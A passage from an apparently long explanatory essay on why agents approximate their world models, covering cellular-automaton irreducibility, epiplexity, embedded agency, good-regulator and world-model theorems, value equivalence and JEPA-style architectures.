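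Rule 30 looks just as simple in the table, but it produces patterns that seem random, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut.

Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and explain why complex systems are so hard to understand. Few suspected cases have been proved. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, knew of a proof for only one of the 256 rules, rule 110. Rule 110 can imitate any computer program, so a general method for predicting its long-run behaviour would also predict that of every program, which is impossible.

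Irreducibility also forces approximation only on an agent that is short of time. If a process takes one step a second, a computer that simulates a million steps a second can forecast it exactly almost twelve days ahead after one second of work. An irreducible process can also have easy special cases. In 1984 Bill Gosper published an algorithm for the Game of Life that saves and reuses its results for small areas of the grid. On regular patterns it can skip billions of steps and still give the exact result, even though Life can imitate any computer program.

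### Exact answers to coarser questions

An agent that cannot follow every cell may still be able to predict the system in less detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single value, and looked for a new rule that would predict these values without using the original cells.

For example, they took blocks of three cells under rule 146, whose patterns look random. A block counts as 1 if all three of its cells are 1, and as 0 otherwise. Three 1s in a row can only come from five at the previous step, those five from seven, and those seven from nine. So after three steps, a block is 1 only if it and both neighbouring blocks were 1 at the start. An agent that uses this simple block rule has a coarse model, because it can't tell which cells are 1 in a block marked 0, but its predictions about blocks are always correct.

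The search succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules, including some of every type. Rule 30 was among the 16 for which it failed, and Israeli and Goldenfeld didn't know whether this was due to something deep about those rules or to the limits of their computers.

The longer *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* required every coarse rule to hold exactly, because there was no obvious way to define one that was only slightly wrong. It also argued that coarse descriptions become easier to find as the blocks get larger, until almost every cellular automaton has one.

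However, a coarse description can be exact and nearly useless. Rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, so an observer who asks only whether a block of five cells reads 01010 can always answer "no" after the first step. This was their only simple coarse description of a rule known to be irreducible. They showed that less trivial cases are possible, but their example runs rule 110 and a simple rule side by side in the same cells, and the coarse description leaves out rule 110. The coarse rule for rule 146 is more useful, but it mostly predicts that large blocks of 1s will shrink and disappear.

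Still, these examples show that a system can be irreducible without forcing an agent to make wrong predictions about it, because the agent can sometimes choose questions it can answer exactly. But the agent's goals may require answers to other questions. A chess player who wants to win, for example, can't consider only the colour of the pieces.

### Real patterns in the Game of Life

Other patterns are useful because they are only mostly reliable. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the Game of Life to discuss them in his 1991 essay *Real Patterns*. A glider is an arrangement of five live cells that moves one square diagonally every four steps. To find where a glider will be after 4,000 steps, a computer could simulate a board of 1,100 by 1,100 cells, which takes almost five billion cell updates. An observer who recognises the glider can divide 4,000 by four to find that it will have moved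 1,000 squares.

If nothing else is on the board, the shortcut is exact. On a crowded board the glider may hit something, so a quick prediction that ignores collisions will sometimes be wrong. The observer can learn what happens in common collisions, which makes the predictions more accurate but the model longer.

Dennett describes a Life pattern large enough to work as a chess-playing computer. Someone who asks what a good chess player would do can often predict the pattern's next move without following a single cell. The prediction might be wrong, but it takes far less work than computing every cell.

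Dennett argued that such patterns are real because they allow a shorter description than a list of every cell. The description may be wrong about some cells, and two observers can reasonably choose different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one more accurate. In data compression terms, they have chosen different trade-offs between size and error. Adding a list of exceptions would make the description of the crowded board lossless, but for a forecaster in a hurry, working out the exceptions is the slow part.

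### Epiplexity and time-bounded entropy

Finzi and colleagues turn this trade-off into a definition. They consider programs that give a probability to every possible piece of data, and allow only those that finish within a time limit T. Among these programs, they choose the P that minimises

(length of P in bits) + (average number of bits needed to encode the data X using P's probabilities).

The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, S_T(X), which measures how much structure an observer with this time limit can usefully learn. The average length of the encoded data is its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures how much of the data still looks random to that observer.

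A million fair coin flips have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but very low epiplexity, since a tiny program can assign 50:50 odds to every flip. Both are small for a long row of alternating 0s and 1s. Data with high epiplexity needs a long model whose predictions save more bits than its length adds.

A pseudorandom generator shows how much the time limit matters. Suppose it stretches a random 256-bit key into a million bits. The output's ordinary entropy is only 256 bits, because the key determines all of it. Finzi and colleagues prove that for an observer limited to efficient algorithms, the time-bounded entropy of a good generator's output is nearly its full length, here a million bits. The epiplexity is close to zero, so such an observer has almost nothing useful to learn from the output.

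The proof assumes that good generators exist, which nobody has shown. A guess at the key is easy to check by running the generator and comparing the output. If every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve, an efficient algorithm could find the key, and no generator would be safe. Most computer scientists believe that some such problems are hard to solve, but whether any are is the unsolved P versus NP problem. Even a proof that some are hard would not show that good generators exist.

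### Three rules, three kinds of difficulty

To estimate these quantities, Finzi and colleagues trained neural networks of the type used in language models. Each network received a row of 64 cells and was trained to predict the row 48 steps later. The largest had nine layers. The results differed sharply between rules.

| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
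| 15 | Predictions quickly became as good as possible | Low | Low |
| 30 | No progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Slow, continuing improvement with more computing | Medium | High |

Rule 15 has such a simple shortcut that the networks had little to learn. Rule 30's output was effectively noise to them. Rule 54 produces moving objects that collide, similar to gliders, and the networks could keep learning from it.

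Applying rule 30 to 64 cells 48 times takes 3,072 simple updates, which an ordinary computer finishes in a few millionths of a second. A short, fast program can therefore predict the outcome perfectly, and by the strict definition both quantities should be close to zero for any time limit that allows those updates. The measured values reflect what networks of this kind managed to learn. A nine-layer network can carry out only so many operations in sequence, so it has no obvious way to work through 48 steps in a single pass.

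Other experiments by Finzi and colleagues support this explanation. A network learned to predict rule 30 perfectly when it had to predict only eight steps. Working out the starting row from the row eight steps later was harder, and the network's predictions remained worse than the best possible.

Limited computing can also affect the probabilities an agent needs when it cannot see everything. In another test with rule 30, the networks had to predict four steps ahead for a row of 32 cells, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. They eventually made the best possible predictions, but the computing they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as if they were testing every possible combination. Five hidden cells have 32 combinations, and 50 would have about 10¹⁵.

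### From patterns to exact simulation

If approximation results from a shortage of computing, enough extra computing should make it unnecessary. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rule 54, this time 64 steps ahead. Some networks had to predict the final row directly. Others first had to write out intermediate rows. The most thorough version wrote one every four steps, so it could simulate the automaton in short stages.

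With a small computing budget, the direct networks did better. As their budget grew, they predicted more accurately and their epiplexity rose, which suggests that they were learning about more of the moving objects and their collisions. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out a row every four steps did better. The total length of the model and the encoded data dropped abruptly, and so did the epiplexity. A short model that apparently just applied the rule had replaced a long one full of special cases.

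This is probably the most direct evidence that approximation can be worthwhile in a predictable world for an agent short of computing power, and that the reason to approximate disappears once the agent has enough. The evidence has gaps. The best network at a low budget had a different design from the best one at a high budget, so no single network switched strategy. Finzi and colleagues also infer the switch to exact simulation from the sudden drop, and call it only the likely explanation. Networks that wrote out two, four or eight rows gained nothing, presumably because each jump was still too long and the extra rows added work.

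They expect such switches to be rare outside simple artificial worlds. A large enough computer could perhaps replace a long model of human language with a simulation of the physics that produced it, but nobody will ever have that computer. They expect extra computing to reveal more structure to learn in natural data.

### An agent inside its own world

Real agents are part of the world they have to predict. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, can hold the whole game in his mind, and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside her environment and is smaller than it is. A complete model of that environment would have to include a complete model of her, which they say can't fit inside her own head.

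An agent with ten bits of memory can be in 1,024 different states. If the world it belongs to has 30 bits in total, that world can be in about a billion states, so each state of the agent's memory has to stand for about a million states of the world on average. The agent therefore cannot always know exactly which state the world is in, however fast it thinks.

This argument assumes that all the billion states can occur. In a regular world, most never do. If the world only passes through a fixed sequence of 1,000 states, ten bits are enough to number them, and the agent can know the complete state of the world, including its own memory. A description can include itself without paradox. For example, a library catalogue can list itself among the books, and programmers have written many short programs that print their own full text.

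Another commenter on *Embedded World-Models* thinks an embedded agent might be able to hold an exact model, and Demski and Garrabrant partly agree. They accept that an agent smaller than the world could know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state, but still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. A short description of the world can fit in the agent's memory, but the agent would still lack the time to compute everything that follows from it.

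An agent inside a fully predictable world may still lack the computation to predict everything in it. Suppose the agent tries to forecast the next hour by simulating the whole world step by step. The simulation has to reproduce every operation that the agent's own computer carries out during that hour. If reproducing an operation takes at least one operation, this uses up all the operations available in the hour and leaves none for the rest of the world. The simulation therefore cannot finish before the hour ends. The agent can forecast the whole world, itself included, only if it finds a shortcut.

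Shortcuts are common in worlds like that of rule 15, but they are too simple to contain an agent. A world complicated enough to contain one, such as the Game of Life, can also contain irreducible processes. An agent could in principle live in a mostly regular part of such a world. People do something similar when they rely on sunrise times and train timetables, but their exact predictions cover only a small part of what happens around them.

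### What happens when the truth is too big to consider?

Most theories of ideal learning assume that the learner starts with a list of possible worlds that includes the real one, and rules out the others as evidence arrives. An agent much smaller than its world may be unable to store even one accurate description of it. Demski and Garrabrant warn that such an agent's beliefs may never settle.

Suppose a light is on for one day and off for the next, forever. An agent checks it every hour and considers only two theories, that the light is on 90% of the time at random or that it is off 90% of the time at random. Each day the evidence seems to favour one theory overwhelmingly, and the next day's evidence cancels it. The agent's beliefs swing back and forth without end, even though the world is perfectly predictable.

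A small agent can predict almost as well as the best of several theories by spreading its trust over them and shifting it, in the standard way, towards those that predict well. If it starts with equal trust in 1,000 theories, it loses at most about ten bits of predictive accuracy compared with the best one, however long it runs. All 1,000 may be false, so this guarantees only that the agent will predict about as well as its best approximation.

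### Predicting oneself

Some predictions fail because the prediction itself changes the outcome, however large or fast the predictor is. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone trying to map the route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build the road somewhere else, so any map the mapmaker publishes will be wrong.

The same trick proves that no program can correctly predict every agent:

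1. Suppose a program exists that reads the complete description of any agent and always says correctly whether the agent will press a red or a green button.
2. Build an agent that runs this program on the agent's own description and then presses the other button.
3. If the program says "red", the agent presses green. If it says "green", the agent presses red. Either way, the program is wrong, so it cannot always be correct.

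Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can always tell whether another will stop works in a similar way. The agent in step 2 is fully deterministic, and an outside observer can predict its choice if they don't tell it the prediction. But the agent cannot predict its own choice, even with unlimited computing power, because that choice depends on what it predicts.

The proof applies only to an agent that acts against its own predictions. Someone who predicts that they will press the red button, and then presses it, is right. Most agents have no reason to defy their own predictions, so the limit on self-prediction seldom forces them to be wrong.

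In rock-paper-scissors, each player wants to predict the other and avoid being predicted, but they cannot both succeed. In the game-theoretic solution, both players choose each option with a probability of one third. Each can then know the other's true probabilities, so both models are exact. A fully deterministic world contains no real chance for the players to use, but a pseudorandom generator would work against an opponent without enough computing power to find its key.

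*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that even AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI.

### The big world hypothesis

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, who work on reinforcement learning (teaching agents by reward), proposed in 2024 that for many learning problems the world is much bigger than the agent. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) explain that, as a result, an agent without room for the best permanent solution should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current surroundings. For instance, a delivery driver who cannot memorise every street in a country might learn the current town's streets and forget the last town's.

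*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The two ideas are compatible if the shared model is approximate.

Earlier studies of the big world hypothesis gave the agent a small memory. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside a deterministic world like the Game of Life. The agent is a finite patch of cells on an infinite grid, so it is always smaller than the world, however large it grows. They prove that, whatever the agent's size, some patterns of behaviour are too complicated for its memory to produce.

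They then consider agents that seek what they call interactivity, which is how much knowing an agent's past behaviour reduces the Kolmogorov complexity of its future behaviour. An agent that repeats one action scores almost nothing because its future is simple, and so does an agent that acts at random, because its past does not help to predict its future. An agent that keeps repeating the same random string of 1,000 bits can score up to about 1,000, but it needs about 1,000 bits of memory to do so. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest possible score depends on the agent's capacity.

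Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed in general, so they also define a practical version of their measure. It compares the prediction errors of an agent that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. They prove that an agent seeking a high score on this measure is limited by its capacity and does worse if it stops learning.

The part about learning follows almost directly from the definition, because an agent that has stopped learning is identical to its frozen copy and scores zero. We can conclude little from this about agents with other goals. A thermostat or a checkers program gains nothing by making its own behaviour ever more complicated, and can stop learning once it does its job well. The formal model doesn't show that an agent needs to keep learning, even though it shows that there is always more to learn in a big enough world.

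Lewandowski and colleagues tested the idea with agents that observed only their own actions, so nothing outside the agents could surprise them. Even so, agents with ordinary nonlinear networks soon failed to produce behaviour that they could keep learning to predict. Agents with simpler, linear networks succeeded, and deeper linear networks did better.

### Unpredictable for whom?

Someone who believes that only unpredictability forces approximation can reply that all these worlds are unpredictable to their agents. A chess player cannot predict the end of the game, and a network with nine layers cannot predict rule 30. On this view, it doesn't matter to the agent that a being with unlimited time could do better.

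This reply is true by definition unless there is a separate standard for what an agent can predict. Time-bounded entropy provides such a standard, because it depends on a stated budget and not on whether a particular agent fails. An observer could then discover that an agent gets something wrong that it could have predicted within its budget, as seems to have happened with rule 30.

But a budget is a fact about the agent, so a defender who uses this definition has accepted the rival explanation, that agents approximate because their resources are limited, and only reworded it. The two explanations still differ on what would remove the need to estimate.

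| What the agent has to predict | Would more computing help? | Would better measurements help? |
|---|---|---|
| The result of a chess position | Yes, with enough of it the answer is exact | No, the players already see everything |
| The next digit of a pseudorandom generator | Yes, it could find the key | Yes, if the agent could see the key |
| The weather on one street in a month's time | No | Hardly |
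| The toss of a fair coin, if it is truly random | No | No |

Players once had to judge many seven-piece chess endings by experience. They can now look them up because computers improved, not because the endings became more predictable.

The reply also creates a problem for the defender's idea of an exact model. An agent without the key can do no better than give each binary digit from a good generator a one-half probability of being 1. If the digits count as random for this agent, then one half is the true probability for it, and its model is exact. By the same reasoning, the best model that any agent's resources allow is exact. Unpredictability would then never force an agent to approximate, which is the opposite of what the defender set out to show.

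## How accurate a world model does a capable agent need?

An agent that lacks the resources for an exact model still needs to know how accurate its model has to be. The claim that agents need approximate world models can mean that they need at least a certain accuracy, or that they need no more than that. Proving that agents need a model doesn't show that a rough one is enough, and agents that can ignore most of the world may still need a model.

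The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a capable agent needs much of a world model. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), he argued that the world is its own best model because it is always complete and up to date, so a robot that senses it often enough has little use for a stored description. One of his group's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices. The part that drove Herbert up to a can sent no signal to the arm, which started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped.

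Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there are limits to what a creature can do without concepts. One limit is that an agent can sense only the present. The robot Herbert could check whether its wheels had stopped, but no sensor could detect what would happen if it pushed a can it had not yet touched.

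### The good regulator theorem

The best-known argument that agents need models is older than Brooks's robots. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that tries to keep some outcome as constant as possible, as a heating system does with the temperature of a room. They measured success by the entropy of the outcome, which is zero if the outcome never varies. Their proof is short:

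1. Suppose that in one state of the system, the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B.
2. It could always choose whichever outcome is more common overall. The outcomes would then vary less, so the regulator was not the best possible.
3. The best regulator therefore always produces the same outcome in the same state. If several actions produce that outcome, it can keep one and drop the others.
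4. The simplest of the best regulators thus takes one fixed action in each state.

Conant and Ashby call this fixed assignment of actions to states a model of the system. They accept that other regulators can work equally well without being models, but consider them unnecessarily complex.

The good regulator theorem uses a weak definition of "model". Any regulator with one fixed action for each state of the system qualifies, so a heater that stays on at full power whatever the weather counts as a model of the weather. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it doesn't have to infer it. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, says the original paper may have the most misleading title and summary he has seen in mathematics.

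Wentworth's repaired version adds a memory. The regulator receives information about the system, stores part of it, and only later learns which of many possible decisions it has to make. A doctor is in this position when taking notes on a patient before knowing which treatment decisions will come up. Suppose any two different beliefs about the patient would call for different treatments in at least one of those decisions. If the doctor has to choose perfectly and keep the notes as short as possible, the notes must contain the probability of each possible condition, given what the doctor has seen, and nothing else.

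This is a real model, but the theorem assumes perfect decisions, which no real agent makes. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator in a model-like way. This result covers many more agents, but it is partly a fact about the observer.

### Finding a model by asking for bets

A theorem from Google DeepMind, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), specifies how accurate an imperfect agent's world model must be. The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and rules that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with some probability P, and a world model is a list of estimates of these probabilities.

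The agent receives goals with up to n sub-goals each and is allowed a failure rate δ. Its probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof extracts the agent's model by giving the agent goals that amount to bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and someone wants to know how often a push opens the door, according to the robot's model.

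1. Give the robot a choice of two goals. It can raise its left arm and then push the door 25 times, with the door opening at most k times. Or it can raise its right arm and then push the door 25 times, with the door opening more than k times.
2. See which arm it raises. It has no influence over how often the door opens, so the arm shows which result it treats as more likely.
3. Repeat this for every k from 0 to 25, and find the value at which the robot switches from the right arm to the left.
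4. Divide that value by 25 to estimate the probability that the door opens.

If the door really opens half the time, the two results are equally likely at k = 12. At k = 11, "more than 11" has a 65% chance and "at most 11" has 35%, so a robot with a failure rate of 10% has to raise its right arm. At k = 13 the odds are reversed. The robot must therefore switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 48% or 52%.

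Each push involves two sub-goals and the raised arm is one more, so 25 pushes make a goal with n = 51. Richens and colleagues prove that the error of an estimate obtained in this way is never more than

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Sub-goals n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5,001 | 0.0105 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 5,001 | 0.032 |
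| 0.001 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.0067 |
| 0 or 1 | Any below 1 | Any above 1 | 0 |

A hundred times as many steps cut the permitted error to a tenth. In the third row, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must still know the probability to within about three percentage points, provided it can handle such long goals. In the fourth row, the permitted error is more than six times the probability, so an agent with modest goals can be badly wrong about rare events.

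The last row matters most for the question of approximation. If the result of every action is certain, P is always 0 or 1 and the bound allows no error. So in a finite world that the agent can see completely, its model can be approximate only where transitions are random. If none are random, a capable agent needs an exact model of what each action does next.

The bets alone don't prove that the robot is certain. It can place the same 26 bets whether the door never opens or opens 2% of the time, since 25 pushes will most likely all fail in either case. The estimate is zero for both doors, which is exactly right only for the first. The theorem also assumes that the agent achieves its goals, but doesn't cover how the agent could do the necessary computing. A chess program, for example, has an exact model of each individual move but still cannot meet the theorem's standard for long goals.

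### How much does the theorem prove?

The theorem applies only to agents that pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result, the probabilities of outcomes can't be inferred from its choices, even if it always chooses the best action. A robot that only wants to open a door now has to know that pushing is more likely to work than pulling, but not how likely either is to work.

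This helps to reconcile the theorem with Brooks's view. An agent in the theorem's world can observe the state at any time, so it doesn't need a stored description of the present, but it does need to know what its actions would do. Herbert had one job and could do it with fixed reactions, while the theorem concerns agents that can take on a wide range of goals.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error of the extracted probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the method still worked. Goals deeper than about 100 hardly reduced the error further, probably because the remaining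 error was about as large as the error in the agents' own beliefs.

These agents started with explicit models and used them to choose their actions. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from behaviour, but not that an agent built without a model will develop one.

A more basic objection is that the goals test almost directly whether the agent has an accurate world model. A robot that bets correctly on "more than k" for every k must know roughly how often the door opens. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find this class of goals unnatural for a similar reason. The reply is that an agent able to follow any instruction could follow these too, and that the proof needs only a small set of them. That seems fair for a general agent, but many useful agents would fail at these goals,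 and the theorem doesn't show how accurate their models have to be.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that if nobody can learn a good model of some part of the world, no agent can guarantee near-optimal results there on long and varied goals. But an agent without such a guarantee can still do well by correcting its course.

### Agents that act at random or see only part of the world

The original theorem covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that agents that sometimes choose at random must also have a world model, as long as their failure rate is below one half. At a failure rate of one half, the robot could raise either arm at random every time and reveal nothing.

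With N pushes of the door, Cifuentes's limit on the error is

√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.189 for 25 pushes and 0.0134 for 2,500, compared with 0.105 and 0.0105 in the original theorem. The last two terms remain even if P is 0 or 1, so the formula no longer guarantees an exact model of a predictable world. They remain only because of how Cifuentes turns the bets into an estimate. If the door never opens, a robot with a failure rate below one half must favour its left arm from k = 0 onwards, and if the door always opens, the robot must favour its right arm until k = 25. An estimate based on the point where the robot switches arms would therefore be exactly 0 or 1.

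Cifuentes also shows how to recover the probability from simpler goals, which offer a choice between just two sequences of successes and failures, such as one success or ten failures in a row. The original goals combine a huge number of possible sequences. With the simpler goals, the error for agents that don't act at random shrinks almost in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n.

The result still holds if the agent sees only part of the world, or even none of it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the goals have no time limit. A blind robot can achieve them by moving at random until it has pushed the door often enough, so it needs knowledge only for the first bet. It might not notice that it has succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concerned only what the agent observes, it would not need to know the underlying world. He adds that a penalty for slowness might make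 the theorem false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent is competent on average, instead of at every goal. The agent's world model can then have an error that longer goals don't remove. In one version of his bound, an average shortfall of 2% allows an average error of three percentage points, however many steps the goals have. Nayebi also extends the argument to agents that must remember what they can no longer see. He notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

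### An agent with one goal can know much less

Harwood and colleagues measure how little knowledge of the world a single goal requires. They consider an observer who knows only the world's number of states, n, and the number of actions available in each, m. The observer then sees the best policy for one goal, where a policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. Seeing it gives the observer exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the world, for any goal that consists of collecting rewards and doesn't value all states equally.

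The reason is symmetry. Before anyone knows the world, each of the mⁿ possible policies is equally likely to be the best, so finding the best one is like learning the result of a fair draw among mⁿ tickets.

In a world with 20 states and 5 actions, storing the best action for each state takes about 46 bits. A full model of this world contains 1,900 independent probabilities, and recording them to the nearest percentage point would take thousands of bits. An agent may need to know more while it is learning, but once it has the best policy for its one goal, it can forget nearly everything else.

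Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, work out which details an agent with several goals has to remember. Suppose a delivery robot works in two hospitals and reaches a junction that looks the same in both, but it should turn left in one and right in the other. If the robot loses 10 points for a wrong turn and scores, on average, within one point of the best possible result in each hospital, it can take the wrong turn at most 10% of the time. Its memory must therefore contain a clue to which hospital it is in. By their theorem, someone who could read only the memory could name the hospital at least 90% of the time.

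If the robot should turn left at the junction in both hospitals, it doesn't have to tell the hospitals apart there. Yamin and colleagues treat two worlds as interchangeable if the same actions are close to best in both for every goal, even if the worlds work differently in other ways.

### Leaving out details without any loss

According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026), a model needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for its purpose. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also rejects exhaustive reproduction as the goal, but requires a useful model to predict how the world responds to the agent's actions. Under the big world hypothesis, the agent is much smaller than its world, so its model has to leave things out.

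Sometimes this doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Suppose a robot looks after a houseplant. Each morning the soil is either dry or moist, and the robot either waters it or leaves it alone. Watering guarantees moist soil the next morning. Without water, dry soil stays dry and moist soil dries out half the time. The robot earns one point for each morning with moist soil and loses half a point each time it waters, and a point tomorrow is worth 90% of a point today.

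The robot also notices which of ten songs is on the radio and which of ten books is on the table, so it can see 200 states. A coarse model includes only the state of the soil. The values in the table are the total future points for each action, assuming the robot makes the best choices from the next day on.

| Soil | Water it | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 4.31 | 3.88 |
| Moist | 5.31 | 5.34 |

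The robot should water the plant when the soil is dry and leave it alone when it is moist. A full model of all 200 states gives the same four numbers whatever the radio is playing. If the songs come up at random, a lossless record of the room needs more than three bits a day for the songs alone. The coarse model discards this information about the room but is still exact for the task.

A grouping of states is exact in this sense if, for every action, all the states in a group give the same expected reward and the same probability of moving to each group. Computer scientists call this bisimulation. The condition is strict because a detail with no effect on the immediate reward still matters if it affects which group comes next.

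### The cost of an imperfect grouping

Real groupings rarely meet the condition exactly. Suppose the owner opens the curtains on a random half of days, and the sun then dries the soil faster. Moist soil that gets no water has a 55% chance of drying out on those days and a 45% chance on the others. A robot that ignores the curtains uses 50% every day, so its model is approximate as well as coarse.

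The reward it loses has a simple upper limit. Let ε be the model's largest error in any expected reward, p its largest error in the probability of moving to any group or set of groups, W the difference in value between the best and worst groups according to the model, and γ the weight of tomorrow's points, here 0.9. The loss is then at most

2(ε + γpW) / (1 − γ).

The bracketed term bounds the error for a single day. If the model puts probability p on the wrong group, its estimate of the future is wrong by at most pW. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors of all future days, which together count as much as ten full days here. The factor of 2 is there because the model's estimate can be too high for the chosen plan and too low for the best one.

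For the houseplant, ε is 0, p is 0.05 and W is 1.03, so the robot can lose at most 0.93 points. Its actual loss is much smaller. Starting from moist soil, the robot's plan has an expected total of 5.34. The best plan would also water moist soil on days when the curtains are open, which raises the total to 5.40, so ignoring the curtains lowers the robot's expected total by about 1%.

Two things keep the loss small. The robot looks at the soil every morning, so a wrong prediction doesn't carry over into the next day's decision. And the model's error changes the choice only on days when the two actions are almost equally good. The formula allows for much worse cases, in which every error pushes the agent towards a bad choice.

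The formula also explains why patient agents need better models. If γ were 0.99, each day's error would count for a hundred days instead of ten. Richens and colleagues similarly proved that agents that succeed at longer goals must have more accurate models.

### Wrong predictions that give the right values

A model can even make false predictions without making an agent's decisions worse. Suppose a slot machine pays £0 or £2 with equal probability, and a model predicts £1 every time. The prediction is always wrong, but for a player who cares only about average winnings, it gives the correct value of every game.

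Christopher Grimm and colleagues made this idea precise in 2020 and called it value equivalence. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given policy and way of valuing states, if the reward it predicts for the next step plus the discounted value it predicts afterwards equals the true sum. The model can meet this condition without predicting the next state correctly.

Such a model is reliable only for the policies and values it has to serve. A player who needs exactly £2 for a bus fare has a 50% chance of getting it from one game, but under the £1 model the chance is zero. Grimm and colleagues showed that as more policies and values are added, fewer models fit them all, until only the true one is left. This connects the case for simple models with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. An agent with a few fixed aims can use a model that is wrong about almost everything,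 but it needs the true probabilities if it must be ready for any aim.

The most famous program of this kind is MuZero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2019. Its neural network turned a game position into a list of numbers and predicted how each move would change the list. DeepMind trained the network to predict the score, the eventual winner and the moves a longer search would choose, without requiring the numbers to describe the board. MuZero played chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi at least as well as AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, and it also learned 57 Atari video games.

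In 2023 Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's learned model was good at evaluating play similar to MuZero's own but much less reliable for unfamiliar strategies, which limited how much planning could improve the program. Value equivalence would lead us to expect this, since MuZero's training did little to make the model accurate about moves the program would never make.

### LeCun's case for abstract predictions

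An agent that doesn't yet know its future tasks cannot choose which details to keep by their effect on reward. In 2022, the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed another test, which is roughly to keep the details the agent can predict. For example, a driver's view includes thousands of fluttering leaves. Nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and trying to would waste much of a model's capacity.

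Such a model also produces blurred pictures if it has to give a single answer. If a pixel is equally likely to be black or white, the guess with the smallest average squared error is grey, a colour that never appears. This part of LeCun's argument is weaker than his point about wasted capacity. A model that gives each colour a 50% chance is exactly right, and modern video generators avoid blur by picking one possible picture at random.

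LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present scene and a later scene into lists of numbers, called representations. A second network predicts the later representation from the earlier one and, in a robot, from the action taken. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual representations, which favors representations that omit the leaves, which are hard to predict, and keep the car ahead.

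If the first network gives every scene the same numbers, every prediction is perfect, but the numbers carry no information about the scene. Designers have to prevent this collapse. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in November 2025, does it by training the network to spread its representations evenly in all directions.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, is a world model that has been tested on real robot arms. It was trained on more than a million hours of internet video, and then on less than 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. To move an object, the model was given a picture of the desired result and searched for actions whose predicted representation was closest to that of the picture. The arm carried out the first action, and the model repeated the search with a new camera image. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar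 objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. Choosing an action took about 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a model that generated video.

LeWorldModel, a much smaller JEPA from March 2026, trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. It planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pretrained networks and performed competitively on a range of simulated control tasks.

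These results support the claim that an agent can act well without predicting every detail, and that leaving details out saves a lot of computing. They don't show that predicting details is a mistake. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, also from 2025, learned a model that can reconstruct Minecraft's video frames. By practising only inside that model, it became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game after training on recorded play alone.

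Predictability is also an imperfect guide to what matters. Whether a child will run into the road is harder to predict than the colour of the car ahead, but matters much more to the driver. Training a JEPA only to make good predictions does not directly favour keeping information about the child over the colour. The model needs either training that happens to preserve such details or a later stage that learns which ones affect the task.

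## Should intelligence be measured by lossless or lossy compression?

LeCun's architecture omits the fluttering leaves because nobody can predict them, while a lossless compressor has to store every one. If omitting such details is part of intelligence, lossless compression seems a strange way to measure it. But the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who developed the best-known theory linking compression to intelligence and funds the best-known contest based on it, insists on lossless compression.

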